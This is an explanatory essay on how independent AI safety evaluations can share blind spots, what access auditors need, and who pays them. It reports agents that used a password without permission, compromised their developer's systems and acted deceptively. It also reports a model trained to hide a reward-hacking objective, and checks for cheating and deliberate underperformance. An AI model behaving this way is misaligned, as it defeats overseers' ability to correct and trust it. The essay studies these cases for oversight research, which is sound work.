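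An evaluator who uses a developer's own model to analyse that developer's models may share their mistakes. Suppose an agent uses a password it had no permission to use, during what looks like ordinary troubleshooting. A model from the same company, with similar training, may also treat this as ordinary troubleshooting and leave it out of its summary. The evaluator then never reads the transcript and can't correct the mistake. A model willing to deceive its users might also deliberately misreport its own actions or those of a closely related model.

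Using another company's model should reduce the risk of deliberate misreporting, but the 2026 results suggest that it may do little about shared blind spots. The evaluator would do better to use several quite different models and read every transcript that any of them flags. She also needs to read some that none of them flagged. Kim and colleagues recommend checking each combination of judge and judged model against known answers, which requires people to work out some of the answers themselves.

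### One model, two scores

Evaluators can also share a mistake because they use the same software. To play a game or use a computer, a model needs a harness, software that passes it information, carries out its actions and determines how much of its earlier work it can see. Two teams with the same harness may agree on a result that depends as much on the harness as on the model.

The nonprofit ARC Prize made ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games without instructions. Players have to work out the rules and the goal, and the score compares the number of actions they take with the number people needed. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results from September 2026 with two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface and lets the model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter uses features OpenAI designed for its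 own models, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations. GPT-6 Astra's best score was 62.7 per cent with the Standard harness and 99.9 per cent with the Provider Adapter.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
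| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The choice of harness affected Astra's score more than the model's reasoning effort did. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 34 points higher in the Provider Adapter with reasoning effort set to "none" than in the Standard harness at maximum effort.

Both scores are valid. The Standard harness compares companies' models under the same conditions, while the Provider Adapter measures what a model can do with the tools its maker built for it. A widely repeated comparison wrongly mixed the two, setting Astra's 99.9 per cent with the Provider Adapter against the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent with the Standard harness. TNW admits that it published this comparison too. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives only the 99.9 per cent. ARC Prize now reports both results and labels them.

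OpenAI had already objected to the test conditions in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the record grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the older material, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. OpenAI wanted a higher score, but its objection was specific enough for others to check, and ARC Prize's later results for Astra suggest the objection had merit.

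OpenAI had a reason to complain, because a developer gains by pointing out that a harness understates its model's skill at puzzles. A developer has much less reason to tell safety evaluators that their harness understates its model's skill at hacking, because a low score there makes the model easier to release. If two evaluators each used a weak harness for a hacking test, they would get similar low scores, and each would take the other's result as confirmation. Borrowing the developer's harness would probably bring out more of the model's ability, but the evaluator would then have to trust that the developer had supplied its best one.

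### When Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other

In June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their internal safety tests on each other's public models, and published the results on the same day in August. Each company used the other's public API, and both relaxed some of the filters around their own models to allow the tests. Commercial rivals have little reason to protect each other, so this is a useful case of evaluators with separate interests but similar methods.

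*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) covers Anthropic's half of the exercise. A Claude-based agent held thousands of simulated conversations with the models, and Claude Opus 4 scored the results. Overall, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini behaved as well as or better than Anthropic's own models. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with harmful requests, such as planning attacks or making drugs. Every model except o3 showed some sycophancy, flattering users or agreeing with them too readily.

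The judge usually couldn't see which model it was scoring. But if Goel and colleagues are right, judges favour models that make mistakes similar to their own, even when the models' names are hidden. Any such bias was too weak to put Claude ahead of o3, though it could have affected the smaller differences. Bowman and colleagues say automated scoring of such long, odd conversations isn't completely reliable, and they avoid precise comparisons between the two companies' models.

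OpenAI (2025) found that Claude models followed a developer's instructions well when a user tried to override them, but resisted jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's safeguards) less well than o3 and o4-mini. In one jailbreak test, the Claude models appeared to do worse than o3, but the models did about equally well once OpenAI corrected for its automatic grader's errors. On questions designed to tempt models into making things up, Claude models refused to answer up to 70 per cent of the time.

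In one of these tests, OpenAI replayed conversations that its testers had developed to make its own models fail. Claude did well, but OpenAI concedes that it may have weaknesses these conversations didn't test. A test designed to find one model's faults is a poor way to find another's, even when the evaluators want to find them.

OpenAI also noted that the weaknesses Anthropic found in its models generally matched its existing research priorities. The exercise can't show whether both companies had identified the right problems or were overlooking the same ones. OpenAI probably learned more from the less familiar parts of Anthropic's tests, on subjects such as whistleblowing and spirituality. The companies' separate interests did not bring better access. Neither company examined the other's unreleased models, and Anthropic couldn't use tests that require a model's private reasoning.

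### Different methods or common ones?

Knight and Leveson observed that hardware designers work out how backup parts could fail together and change the design, rather than relying on chance to make the parts fail differently. An evaluator could similarly list the ways the developer's test might miss a fault and choose a method that doesn't fail in those ways. For example, if the model may be recognising staged tasks, a second set of staged tasks will add little, but records of real use or an examination of the model's internal workings might add a lot.

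The second method doesn't have to be as good as the first. Suppose one evaluator misses 20 per cent of faults and another misses 40 per cent, but their misses are unrelated. Together they will miss 8 per cent of faults. Two evaluators that each miss 20 per cent, but whose misses have a correlation of 0.5, will together miss 12 per cent.

Adding judges to a panel of language models can make it less accurate even when it makes the panel more independent. When Hossain and colleagues added five weaker judges to six leading ones, the panel was worth 3.8 independent judges instead of 1.9. Yet its majority vote was right 91.5 per cent of the time, compared with 93.3 per cent for GPT, Claude and Grok alone. On a second set of comparisons, about safety, the larger panel did better, by 71.3 per cent to 68.0. Weak judges can harm a panel by outvoting strong ones, but evaluators who are looking for faults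 don't need to vote. If one of them demonstrates a real fault, it doesn't matter that the others missed it. But each additional evaluator may also raise false alarms, which someone has to investigate.

Another remedy is to have a hostile party, someone who wants the first result to be wrong, repeat the evaluation. OpenAI's rerun of ARC-AGI-3 shows why this works, since a friendlier team might have accepted the harness as it was. But a hostile party looks only for errors that would overturn the result it dislikes, and OpenAI had no reason to look for errors that made its scores too high. So a developer should be able to challenge results that make its model look dangerous, and a competitor or outside critic should be able to challenge those that make it look safe. The developer can always rerun a test on its own model, but the critic would need the developer to give her access.

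Planting faults is the most direct way to measure how often evaluators miss the same things. Someone hides faults in a set of logs or trains a model to misbehave, as Anthropic did when it gave a model a hidden objective for teams to discover. If two evaluators each miss 20 per cent of 200 planted faults, they should both miss about eight of the same faults if their misses are independent, and about 24 if the correlation between their misses is 0.5. With only 20 faults, the expected numbers fall to about one and two, and chance could easily account for the difference. The people planting the faults can also only plant those they think of, and they may have the same blind spots as the evaluators.

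No practical number of tests can establish that failures are independent when they are extremely rare. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* makes this argument about systems such as aircraft controls. The AI failures that people fear most are also meant to be very rare, so even if two safety checks fail separately on ordinary planted faults, evaluators can't use that to prove they would fail separately in a catastrophe.

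Publishing an evaluation's protocol lets readers see which steps it shares with earlier work and judge how much weight to give a second result that agrees with the first. A useful protocol would name the harness, the models used as judges and how their scores were checked. Publishing the test materials as well carries risks. Anthropic has been releasing many of its own for other evaluators to use, which saves them a lot of work but makes it more likely that everyone will miss the same faults. Developers could also train their models on the materials.

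But common methods also have benefits. ARC Prize can compare companies' models only because it runs them all with the same Standard harness. A widely used test also gets more scrutiny than one a small team writes and uses once. This scrutiny matters because a flawed test can easily make a model look worse than it is, as OpenAI's grading errors show. After the exchange with Anthropic, OpenAI wanted more standardisation to make such exercises easier to run.

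Evaluators could probably agree on how to report results and run a few common tests for comparison, while deliberately varying the methods they use to look for faults. An outsider who has a month with a new model might spend the first week repeating the developer's main test with a second harness and checking the grader by hand, then spend the other three weeks on something the developer hadn't tried. She is more likely to find something new in those three weeks, but that work is harder to plan because she has to know the developer's methods well enough to see what they would miss.

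## How much expertise and inside access does a competent evaluation need?

To find what a developer's own tests missed, an evaluator has to know those tests and have access to something she can examine. Access ranges from typing questions into a public chatbot, which anyone can do, to reading internal logs and questioning staff, which a few evaluators have done. However skilled an evaluator is, she can answer only the questions her access allows, and a less skilled evaluator would learn less from the same access.

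### What each kind of access can answer

Researchers usually describe a model as a box. With black-box access, an evaluator sees only the model's answers. Grey-box access also lets her observe some of its internal workings, and white-box access lets her observe them without restriction. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) adds "outside-the-box" access, which is access to code, data, documents and internal test results related to the model.

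| Access | What the evaluator examines | A question she can answer | What she still can't tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public product | Answers that have passed the usual filters | Do ordinary users meet biased or harmful behaviour? | What the model could do without its safeguards |
| Black-box, before release | Answers from unreleased versions, sometimes with filters off or private reasoning visible | Can the model do a dangerous task when asked? | Whether a better prompt would have succeeded |
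| Grey-box | Word probabilities, some internal activity, limited further training | How likely is a rare answer? | Much of what happens inside the model |
| White-box | All internal activity, with any kind of further training | Does the model hold information that it doesn't express? | How the company trained, tested and used it |
| Training data, records and staff | Datasets, logs, minutes, interviews | Did the company follow its own rules? | Whatever the company left out |

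An evaluator can have one kind of access without the others. An academic who downloads an open model's weights learns nothing about how the company decided to release it, whereas METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report relied heavily on documents. Evaluators can also have white-box access without the weights leaving the company. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that they can study a model's internal activity through an API or on the developer's premises.

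Even grey-box access can save an evaluator a lot of work. Suppose a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts. With black-box access, she would need about 30,000 attempts for a 95 per cent chance of seeing that answer at least once. If the developer also shows her the probability of each word, she can multiply those probabilities and get an estimate from one query. For example, if the answer has four words with a probability of 0.1 each, its probability is 0.1⁴, or 1 in 10,000. But she has to know which words to check, and the model could phrase the same answer in many other ways.

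A model may also fail a test because it was trained to refuse or because it is holding back. Evaluators can check for this by testing a version without refusal training, training the model briefly on the task, or reading its private reasoning. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5, an AI review of the model's reasoning found many instances of cheating, but also helped METR conclude that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) adds that OpenAI's answers to a checklist made METR more confident that the results were not misleading. METR had to take those answers on trust, although it could read the reasoning itself.

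Specialists disagree about the minimum access an audit needs. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that the minimum should be black-box access, because a system's outputs are direct evidence of how it behaves, while documents only describe it. An evaluator with only documents can't confirm that they describe the real system. This argument is compatible with the view that black-box access is too little for a rigorous audit, since an evaluator who sees only outputs can't explain them.

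Brundage and colleagues link the confidence an audit can justify to the auditors' access. They loosely estimate that an audit lasting a few weeks, with API access, would cost $300,000 to $600,000. The auditors could notice dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out, but they would take most of the company's statements on trust and miss anything it hid. For $1 million or more, a team could spend months with logs, decision records and staff, and might catch a company that reported only its best results or ignored its own release rules. It could still miss an undisclosed training run. To detect deliberate deception, auditors would need continuous access, authority to examine any system and tamper-evident records, at a cost of several million dollars a year. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues did not think this was feasible yet, so for now even good auditors have to assume that the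 developer is mostly honest.

### Four teams and a planted objective

The most direct evidence that access matters comes from an experiment at Anthropic. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to do whatever it believed would score highly with reward models, the programs that rate a model's answers during training. They first gave it invented documents about errors that reward models supposedly make, such as favouring recipes that contain chocolate, then trained it to exploit some of these errors and not to reveal its objective. The model also exploited other errors that appeared only in the documents.

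Four teams who didn't know the objective had three days to investigate the model. Three had its weights and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only question the model through an API and did not find it. The successful teams' methods included searching the training data, trying to prompt the model into behavior that would reveal the objective, and using sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into patterns that people can label.

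The result fits the case for deeper access, but four teams is a small sample. If access made no difference and exactly one team failed, it would be the API team one time in four. The three successful teams all had both the weights and the data, so their success doesn't show which mattered more. The data may have been unusually helpful, because it contained documents describing the errors the model was exploiting. A model that picked up a bad objective by accident might have no such documents in its training data.

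Anthropic designed the whole exercise, including the fault and the time limit, so it could score the teams against a known answer. Nobody can do that with a real model. Teams in such an exercise can also assume that there is something to find, whereas an evaluator who finds nothing in a real model has to decide when to stop looking. In a later part of the study, researchers who knew the answer found that the model would reveal the fault when they had it write the user's side of a conversation. This technique doesn't require access to the weights, though public chatbots don't normally allow it. A more inventive team with black-box access might therefore have done better.

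### Six days at OpenAI

The investigation after the attack on Hugging Face tested what outsiders could do with a developer's internal records. METR's Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra and Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt agreed terms with OpenAI on 29 July 2026 and planned to spend two days on site. OpenAI invited them back on 5 and 6 August, and again on 15 and 16 August, to address gaps they had found in the evidence. Six of their seven questions resembled ones METR had already published for investigations of this kind. OpenAI asked for the seventh, which was whether the hacking test itself had contributed to the agents' behaviour.

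OpenAI also chose the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July. Its agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May and continued to compromise OpenAI's own systems after 13 July, but Wijk and colleagues had agreed not to cover either. They also did not examine the security breach itself. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the company had separately hired advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate key findings.

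The investigators could read the agents' private reasoning and spoke at some length with nine OpenAI researchers. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to ask for each dataset. They also could not run the internal model behind about 95 per cent of the agents. OpenAI said it had closed that model to its own researchers too. So the investigators could describe what the model had done, but could not test whether it would have behaved differently under other instructions.

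METR took no payment, but over six days of work it accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. That alone is within the range Brundage and colleagues estimate for the cost of an entire basic audit. OpenAI also raised the investigators' usage limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens (words or parts of words) a minute.

They needed that speed because nobody could have read the evidence unaided. There were about 1,300 transcripts, often many millions of tokens long. Even at 2 million tokens per transcript, or roughly 1.5 million words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 100 hours to read one and about 65 working years to read them all.

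The investigators' AI agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, some of it wrong. One agent left a large amount of data out of a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. One failed to make clear that an action was malicious and deceptive. A second, asked to review the case, suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, partly because the other agents had approved the action. Wijk and colleagues think a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of these errors.

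The investigators were better placed to check whether the evidence was complete. They picked 100 messages at random from the agents' message board and tried to trace each one to a transcript. From this they estimated that the agents in their transcripts were responsible for well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity on the board. Most of the transcripts seemed to be missing small parts, so the investigators had records of slightly more than 90 per cent of the activity. An evaluator can learn this technique from any auditor, but the investigators could use it only because OpenAI supplied both the messages and the transcripts.

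OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, except for the general scope and terms of the work. The investigators' private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased others. They say OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where the report notes it. They also admit that they worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some of their editing decisions.

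One reader who replied to the LessWrong post *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* praised the investigators but thought no other industry would call such a report independent, and wanted outsiders to have the kind of access that US air-crash investigators have. Another thought the report was much better than having only OpenAI's account. Both views are reasonable. The investigators had relevant expertise, and OpenAI kept giving them more evidence, but they had no right to investigate beyond the agreed questions and dates.

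### Evaluators who need no invitation

Some of the most influential outside tests of AI have involved no cooperation from developers. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) ran photographs of 1,270 members of parliament through face-analysis products from IBM, Microsoft and Face++. The products misjudged the sex of at most 0.8 per cent of lighter-skinned men, but up to 34.7 per cent of darker-skinned women. When Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test the following year, all three companies had reduced their errors for darker-skinned women. Amazon's product, which the first study had not covered, misjudged about 31 per cent of them. The contrast suggests, but can't prove, that publicity had pushed the three companies to improve.

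Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) later made the general case for such work in *Outsider Oversight*. They compared audits in finance, environmental protection and health, and concluded that audits alone were unlikely to hold developers accountable. Much depends on the surrounding institutions that determine who may audit, what auditors may see and what happens afterwards.

*Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) points out that outsiders can also notice things that a controlled test would miss, because they see how people actually use a system. But they can't examine an unreleased model or one that a company uses only internally. They also usually can't tell whether the company has fixed the cause of a fault or only the examples that outsiders published. Auditors sometimes get deeper access without a developer's help. According to *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024), auditors of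 a welfare-fraud system in Rotterdam could control its parameters and see what it was meant to learn.

Uninvited testers also take legal and personal risks. Developers' terms of service often prohibit the tests, and companies have suspended researchers who reported flaws, according to Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*. The underlying study examined seven developers, and none offered comprehensive protection. A speaker in the talk *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming* said that researchers without connections to leading laboratories feared losing their accounts and their chances of a job there. So even evaluators with no ties to a developer may have reason not to offend it.

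*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) proposes that developers make two commitments to protect researchers who test their systems. The first is not to take legal action against anyone who tests in good faith and follows published rules. The second is to make reasonable efforts not to penalise these researchers' accounts, to reinstate any that were wrongly penalised, and to offer an appeal. A company could not refuse research on the grounds that it might harm the company's interests. *HackerOne launches Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor* (SiliconANGLE, 2026) reports that HackerOne, which runs security-testing programmes for companies, launched a standard form of authorisation in January 2026. It protects researchers only when they test the systems of organisations that have adopted it.

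US law still leaves researchers who test AI partly exposed to liability. The Copyright Office has said that common methods of testing AI do not violate the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which restricts breaking digital locks (Alger, 2024, *US Copyright Office states common AI research does not violate DMCA*), but it did not grant an exemption. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* warns that researchers who bypass encryption for purposes other than security, such as studying bias, may still be liable. Anti-hacking law is a separate risk. Security researchers told Lawfare that even an exemption didn't always settle their fears.

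A researcher who finds a flaw also needs somewhere to report it. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposed a standard form for reporting flaws, programmes at every developer to receive the reports, and a way to pass them on to others who might be affected. Passing them on matters because a prompt that defeats one company's safeguards often works on another's, so a tester who tells only the first company, as is usual, leaves the others exposed. These proposals would help outsiders get their findings considered, but wouldn't give them any more inside access.

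### How much access should developers give?

Developers favour limiting access to what each task requires. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose member companies build advanced AI, wants access to depend on the purpose of the assessment and the assessor's qualifications. It wants assessors to receive only the information they need, and only after showing that they can protect it. For example, an assessor repeating a developer's test needs a nearly identical model and the original procedure, but one running her own tests may need little more than a representative model and existing documents.

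The developers' security concerns are justified. An evaluator may be able to work out details of a model's design from its word probabilities alone, and someone who steals her notes on how to defeat its safeguards could use them. Evaluators can also be hacked. METR (2026) disclosed that in March one of its researchers had left an access key on an internet server running an app written with AI help. The app silently failed to ask for a login, which left the server open for several days, and an attacker took the key. The key gave access only to public models, and the researcher had no access to sensitive material.

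Evaluators and researchers who study their work complain more about short deadlines and limited access. Charnock and colleagues report that Apollo and the UK institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, while under the EU's code of practice at least 20 working days is appropriate for most evaluations. With three weeks or less, evaluators usually can't design new tests or rerun ones that failed. But the developer's staff must support longer tests, and the model may change before release.

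According to Mother Jones, METR said in October 2026 that outside experts studying unreleased models would ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee working on similar questions. This is hard to reconcile with a rule that evaluators get only the information they need, because investigators often can't say in advance what they need, and the most useful document may be one they didn't know existed.

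The Forum's principle is sensible for a narrow question, such as whether a filter blocks a particular kind of request. It becomes a problem when the developer decides both the question and the minimum information needed to answer it. One remedy would be for the evaluator to conclude only what her access supports. After a week with an API, she could report that she had failed to elicit a dangerous ability, but not that the model lacked it. A developer that wanted the stronger conclusion would then have a reason to offer more access. More access would raise her chance of discovering a fault, but to meet DeAngelo's definition of audit quality she would also have to be free to report it.

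### Which skills can people learn only at a developer?

Much of the expertise an evaluation needs comes from outside AI companies. For example, a biologist is more likely than a programmer to notice that a test of biological knowledge measures general microbiology and provides little evidence of whether a model could help make a weapon. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that developers sometimes lack such expertise and that few people combine it with technical knowledge of AI. Developers often bring in specialists to help design internal tests, which is useful, but those specialists are not then independent reviewers of the tests.

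Social scientists have skills that developers may undervalue. A survey specialist who didn't know how a language model works could have spotted the flaws in Anthropic's survey of its staff about Claude's research ability. Professional auditors know how to draw a sample, compare records that should agree and ask different people the same question, but they would need help to understand what the records meant. Brundage and colleagues suggest that large professional firms work with AI specialists, under a lead auditor who takes responsibility for the whole audit.

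Researchers can learn some technical skills outside developers by working on models with public weights. They can train these models further and study their internal activity, although methods that work on them may not work on the largest private models. It is harder to learn outside developers how training goes wrong at the largest scale, because few other organisations can afford to train such models. Knowledge of a particular company's tools, records and habits exists only at that company.

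But an evaluator doesn't always have to take a job there to get it. The investigators at OpenAI first thought that "PHASEONE", a word that kept appearing in the agents' messages, meant a stage of a project. On their third visit they learned that it was an agent's name. They had plenty of expertise, but they needed more time with the material and with people who could explain it. A former employee might save a team some of that time. If she left too recently to lead an audit, Brundage and colleagues would let her join as a subcontractor with a narrow technical task. They recognise that she might end up doing all the real work while someone else led the audit in name only, and suggest that lead auditors sign their findings.

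Nobody seems to have measured how much having worked at a developer improves an evaluator's chance of finding a fault. Anthropic's experiment varied the teams' access and did not set out to compare their backgrounds. A similar experiment could give former developer staff, academics and professional auditors the same model, records and time. If a mixed team found as many planted faults as the former staff, evaluators would have less reason to recruit from the companies they examine.

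## Who should choose and pay the evaluator?

Even an evaluator with enough skill and access to discover a fault may have a financial reason not to report it. Suppose she earns fees from a developer and finds something serious. If she reports it, the developer becomes less likely to hire her again. If she suppresses it, she keeps the developer's goodwill but risks exposure. She gains by suppressing it when

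δ*F* > *pL*

Here *F* is the value of the future fees she could earn from the developer, δ is how much a bad report lowers her chance of being rehired, *p* is the chance that someone discovers the suppression, and *L* is what she loses if they do.

Suppose, for illustration, that the future fees are worth $5 million and a bad report lowers the evaluator's chance of getting them by 40 percentage points. Reporting honestly would then cost her $2 million on average (0.4 × 5). If suppressing the report has a 5 per cent chance of being discovered, and she would lose $20 million if it were, suppression would cost her $1 million on average (0.05 × 20), so she does better by keeping quiet.

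Reformers can lower the cost of honesty or raise the expected cost of suppression. If an outside body assigns evaluators at random, an unfavourable report has little effect on an evaluator's future work. With δ at 0.05, honesty would cost her only $250,000, less than the expected cost of suppression. Back-checks, in which someone else repeats part of the evaluation, make suppression riskier. If they cover one evaluation in five and expose suppression in 80 per cent of those, *p* rises from 5 to about 20 per cent. Suppression then costs about $4 million on average, twice the original cost of honesty.

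The sum shows which way the incentive pushes evaluators, though few would do it consciously. If the theory of moral seduction is right, the incentive can influence them anyway. For evaluators who take no fee, *F* can stand for the value of access to the developer's next model.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a trial of both remedies in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, a court-ordered scheme had required highly polluting plants to hire an auditor every year. The auditor visited three times, measured the pollution and reported to the state regulator. The scheme's formal rules were strict. The regulator could strike off auditors for false reports, and no audit firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

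The plants chose their auditors and paid them about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500) on average. A proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

The researchers randomly split 473 plants into two nearly equal groups. Plants in one group kept hiring their own auditors. For the other group, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a central fund. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of these auditors' readings. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the colleges'. The least accurate quarter received 35,000 rupees per audit, and the most accurate half received 52,500.

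Towards the end of the experiment, the colleges also checked some plants that had hired their own auditors, and found that those auditors had falsely reported 29 per cent of readings as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they may have looked more believable than very low ones. The reforms cut false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent, to roughly 5 per cent of readings. Some audit firms worked in both groups at the same time and reported more violations at the plants assigned to them than at the plants that had hired them, so better auditors joining the reformed scheme can't explain the whole difference.

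The plants also cut their average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the other group, and the dirtiest plants made the largest cuts. Those plants had the most to fear from accurate reports, because the regulator saved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off electricity, for extreme violations.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together, so we can't tell from the experiment how much each one contributed. They argue that the parts depend on one another. Without back-checks, a plant could still bribe an auditor it hadn't chosen. Without outside assignment, auditors could still win work by being known as lenient, even if back-checks sometimes caught them. And an auditor whose fee doesn't cover the cost of measuring has a reason to invent the numbers, no matter who assigned her.

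### What AI evaluation lacks

The colleges could return to the same chimney, typically about ten days after the auditor, and measure the same pollutants with the same equipment. The law set a numerical limit for each pollutant, so everyone agreed on what counted as a violation. Some AI tests come close to this, because a second evaluator can rerun a fixed set of hacking tasks on the same version of a model with the same harness. But nobody has a comparable way to measure whether an agent would deceive its developer. If two evaluators read the same logs and disagree, one may have suppressed a finding, or they may honestly differ.

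Copying Gujarat's bonus for accuracy would be risky for the same reason. In Gujarat, a reading that matched the college's was probably right. An AI evaluator paid a bonus for matching a second evaluator would do best to use the second evaluator's methods, which would make the two more likely to miss the same faults.

Random assignment also works better in a large market. Gujarat's scheme had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, and any of them could measure smoke. If only two organisations can investigate a developer's internal agents, choosing between them at random does not protect either well from pressure, because the developer knows it will often meet the same evaluator again. The developer may also still control what the evaluator sees.

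The plants in Gujarat cleaned up because they expected the regulator to act on what auditors reported. Most AI evaluations are not backed by a regulator that can act on them, so more truthful reports might not change developers' behaviour as much. The experiment also did not test whether companies would keep paying into a central fund, because the researchers had raised the money themselves.

### How Andersen and the rating agencies failed

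Arthur Andersen earned millions of dollars in consulting fees from Enron while auditing its accounts. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) blames these fees for Andersen's failure to act on signs of fraud. The fees increased what Andersen stood to lose by upsetting Enron (*F*) but did not make anyone more likely to check the audit (*p*).

Andersen also had a great deal to lose from exposure, and it did not survive the scandal. The whole firm bore that loss, while the people who ran the Enron account had the most to gain from keeping it. Suppression can therefore be in an employee's interest even when it is a very bad risk for her employer.

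The credit rating agencies failed in a slightly different way. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid them to rate mortgage-backed securities. According to Kalkar and colleagues, a bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency would go to another. This made δ very high, because a strict agency could lose the business at once. Investors relied on the ratings until the housing market collapsed.

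Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. Their ratings of the same companies differed more when the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. In 2008, New York's attorney general got rating agencies to agree to charge for their ratings in advance. An agency then receives some income even if the bank seeking a rating goes to a competitor, but the bank can still choose a more lenient agency next time.

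### How AI evaluators are funded now

METR takes no money from developers. Most of its funding comes from donations by foundations, individuals and pooled philanthropic funds, and it also has a small contract with the European AI Office. It received $13.6 million in contributions in 2024, according to CNBC, and its recent $71 million in commitments is far larger. METR needs to raise money partly because it competes for staff with AI companies, whose salaries have been rising fast.

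METR's rules on donations have also become stricter. Before it ruled out gifts from developers' employees, Barnes said in a fundraising post that METR was open to them if the donors were not senior decision-makers and the gifts made up less than half of its funding. Under that limit, almost half of METR's funding could have come from people whose wealth depended on the companies it assessed.

METR still gets free use of developers' models, which Barnes listed among its conflicting incentives. Barnes noted that several companies provided it for general research as well as for particular evaluations. METR used $400,000 worth in the Hugging Face investigation, equal to about 3 per cent of its contributions for 2024. It could use donations to pay for access to public models instead, though that would leave less money for its other work. It can't buy access to an unreleased model unless the developer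 agrees to sell it.

Refusing payment also does not settle who controls the report. METR assessed Claude Opus 5.5 under an unpaid agreement, but Anthropic could review and edit the summary, according to Tom's Guide. METR approved the final text.

AVERI similarly refuses cash from frontier AI companies and their executives but accepts free model use from six companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, as MINT Lab reports. Six suppliers are better than one because an evaluator who loses one company's credits can continue much of her research with the others. But if she is studying that company's models, the others can't replace her free access to the models she needs.

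Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture is much closer to the one that failed at Enron. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its work as an evaluator, and the two companies have run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. Each also expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. An open letter from other evaluators argued that an evaluator working inside a developer should have no other significant business with it.

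The joint business matters even if Accenture's evaluation fee is modest. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the evaluation brings in $10 million and the joint business $200 million. If a harsh report lowered Accenture's chance of keeping the joint business by 5 percentage points, Accenture would lose $10 million on average, as much as if it lost the evaluation contract. Accenture could protect its evaluators from this pressure by keeping their pay and promotion separate from sales to Anthropic, but its senior managers would still be responsible for both the evaluations and the sales.

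DeAngelo's argument for large audit firms applies better to Accenture than to a small nonprofit, because Accenture has many other clients to lose. However, Andersen's large size did not prevent its audit failures.

Anthropic cited the urgency of the work as its reason for paying Accenture directly, and said that long-term funding should come from pooled or government sources. It is also discussing pilots with METR and other nonprofits, which would cover their own costs. That will be easier for METR, which recently raised $71 million, than for a group without similar funding.

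Investors are a third source of funding. Vals AI announced a $40 million round in August 2026. Investment can free an evaluator from depending on next month's fees, but investors expect growth, which makes each large customer more valuable. If they value a company at ten times its yearly revenue, losing a $2 million annual contract could take $20 million off its value. An investor may also own shares in a developer, a financial tie that wouldn't appear in the evaluator's list of customers.

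### Do donors create a dependence of their own?

A donor can put the same pressure on an evaluator as a client can. The evaluator may avoid a finding that would make the donor less likely to renew a grant, and *F* is then the value of the grant. The pressure may favor either reassuring or alarming findings, because some donors have money in AI companies, some believe that AI could destroy humanity, and some fit both descriptions.

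The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which has recommended grants to METR, gets much of its money from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. Tallinn led an early funding round for Anthropic and has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI. A report on Anthropic might therefore help his investment if it is reassuring, or his cause if it is alarming. Schmidt Sciences, another METR donor, is the philanthropy of Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and his wife Wendy. An informed outsider would want to know about these ties, though they don't show that either donor has tried to influence METR.

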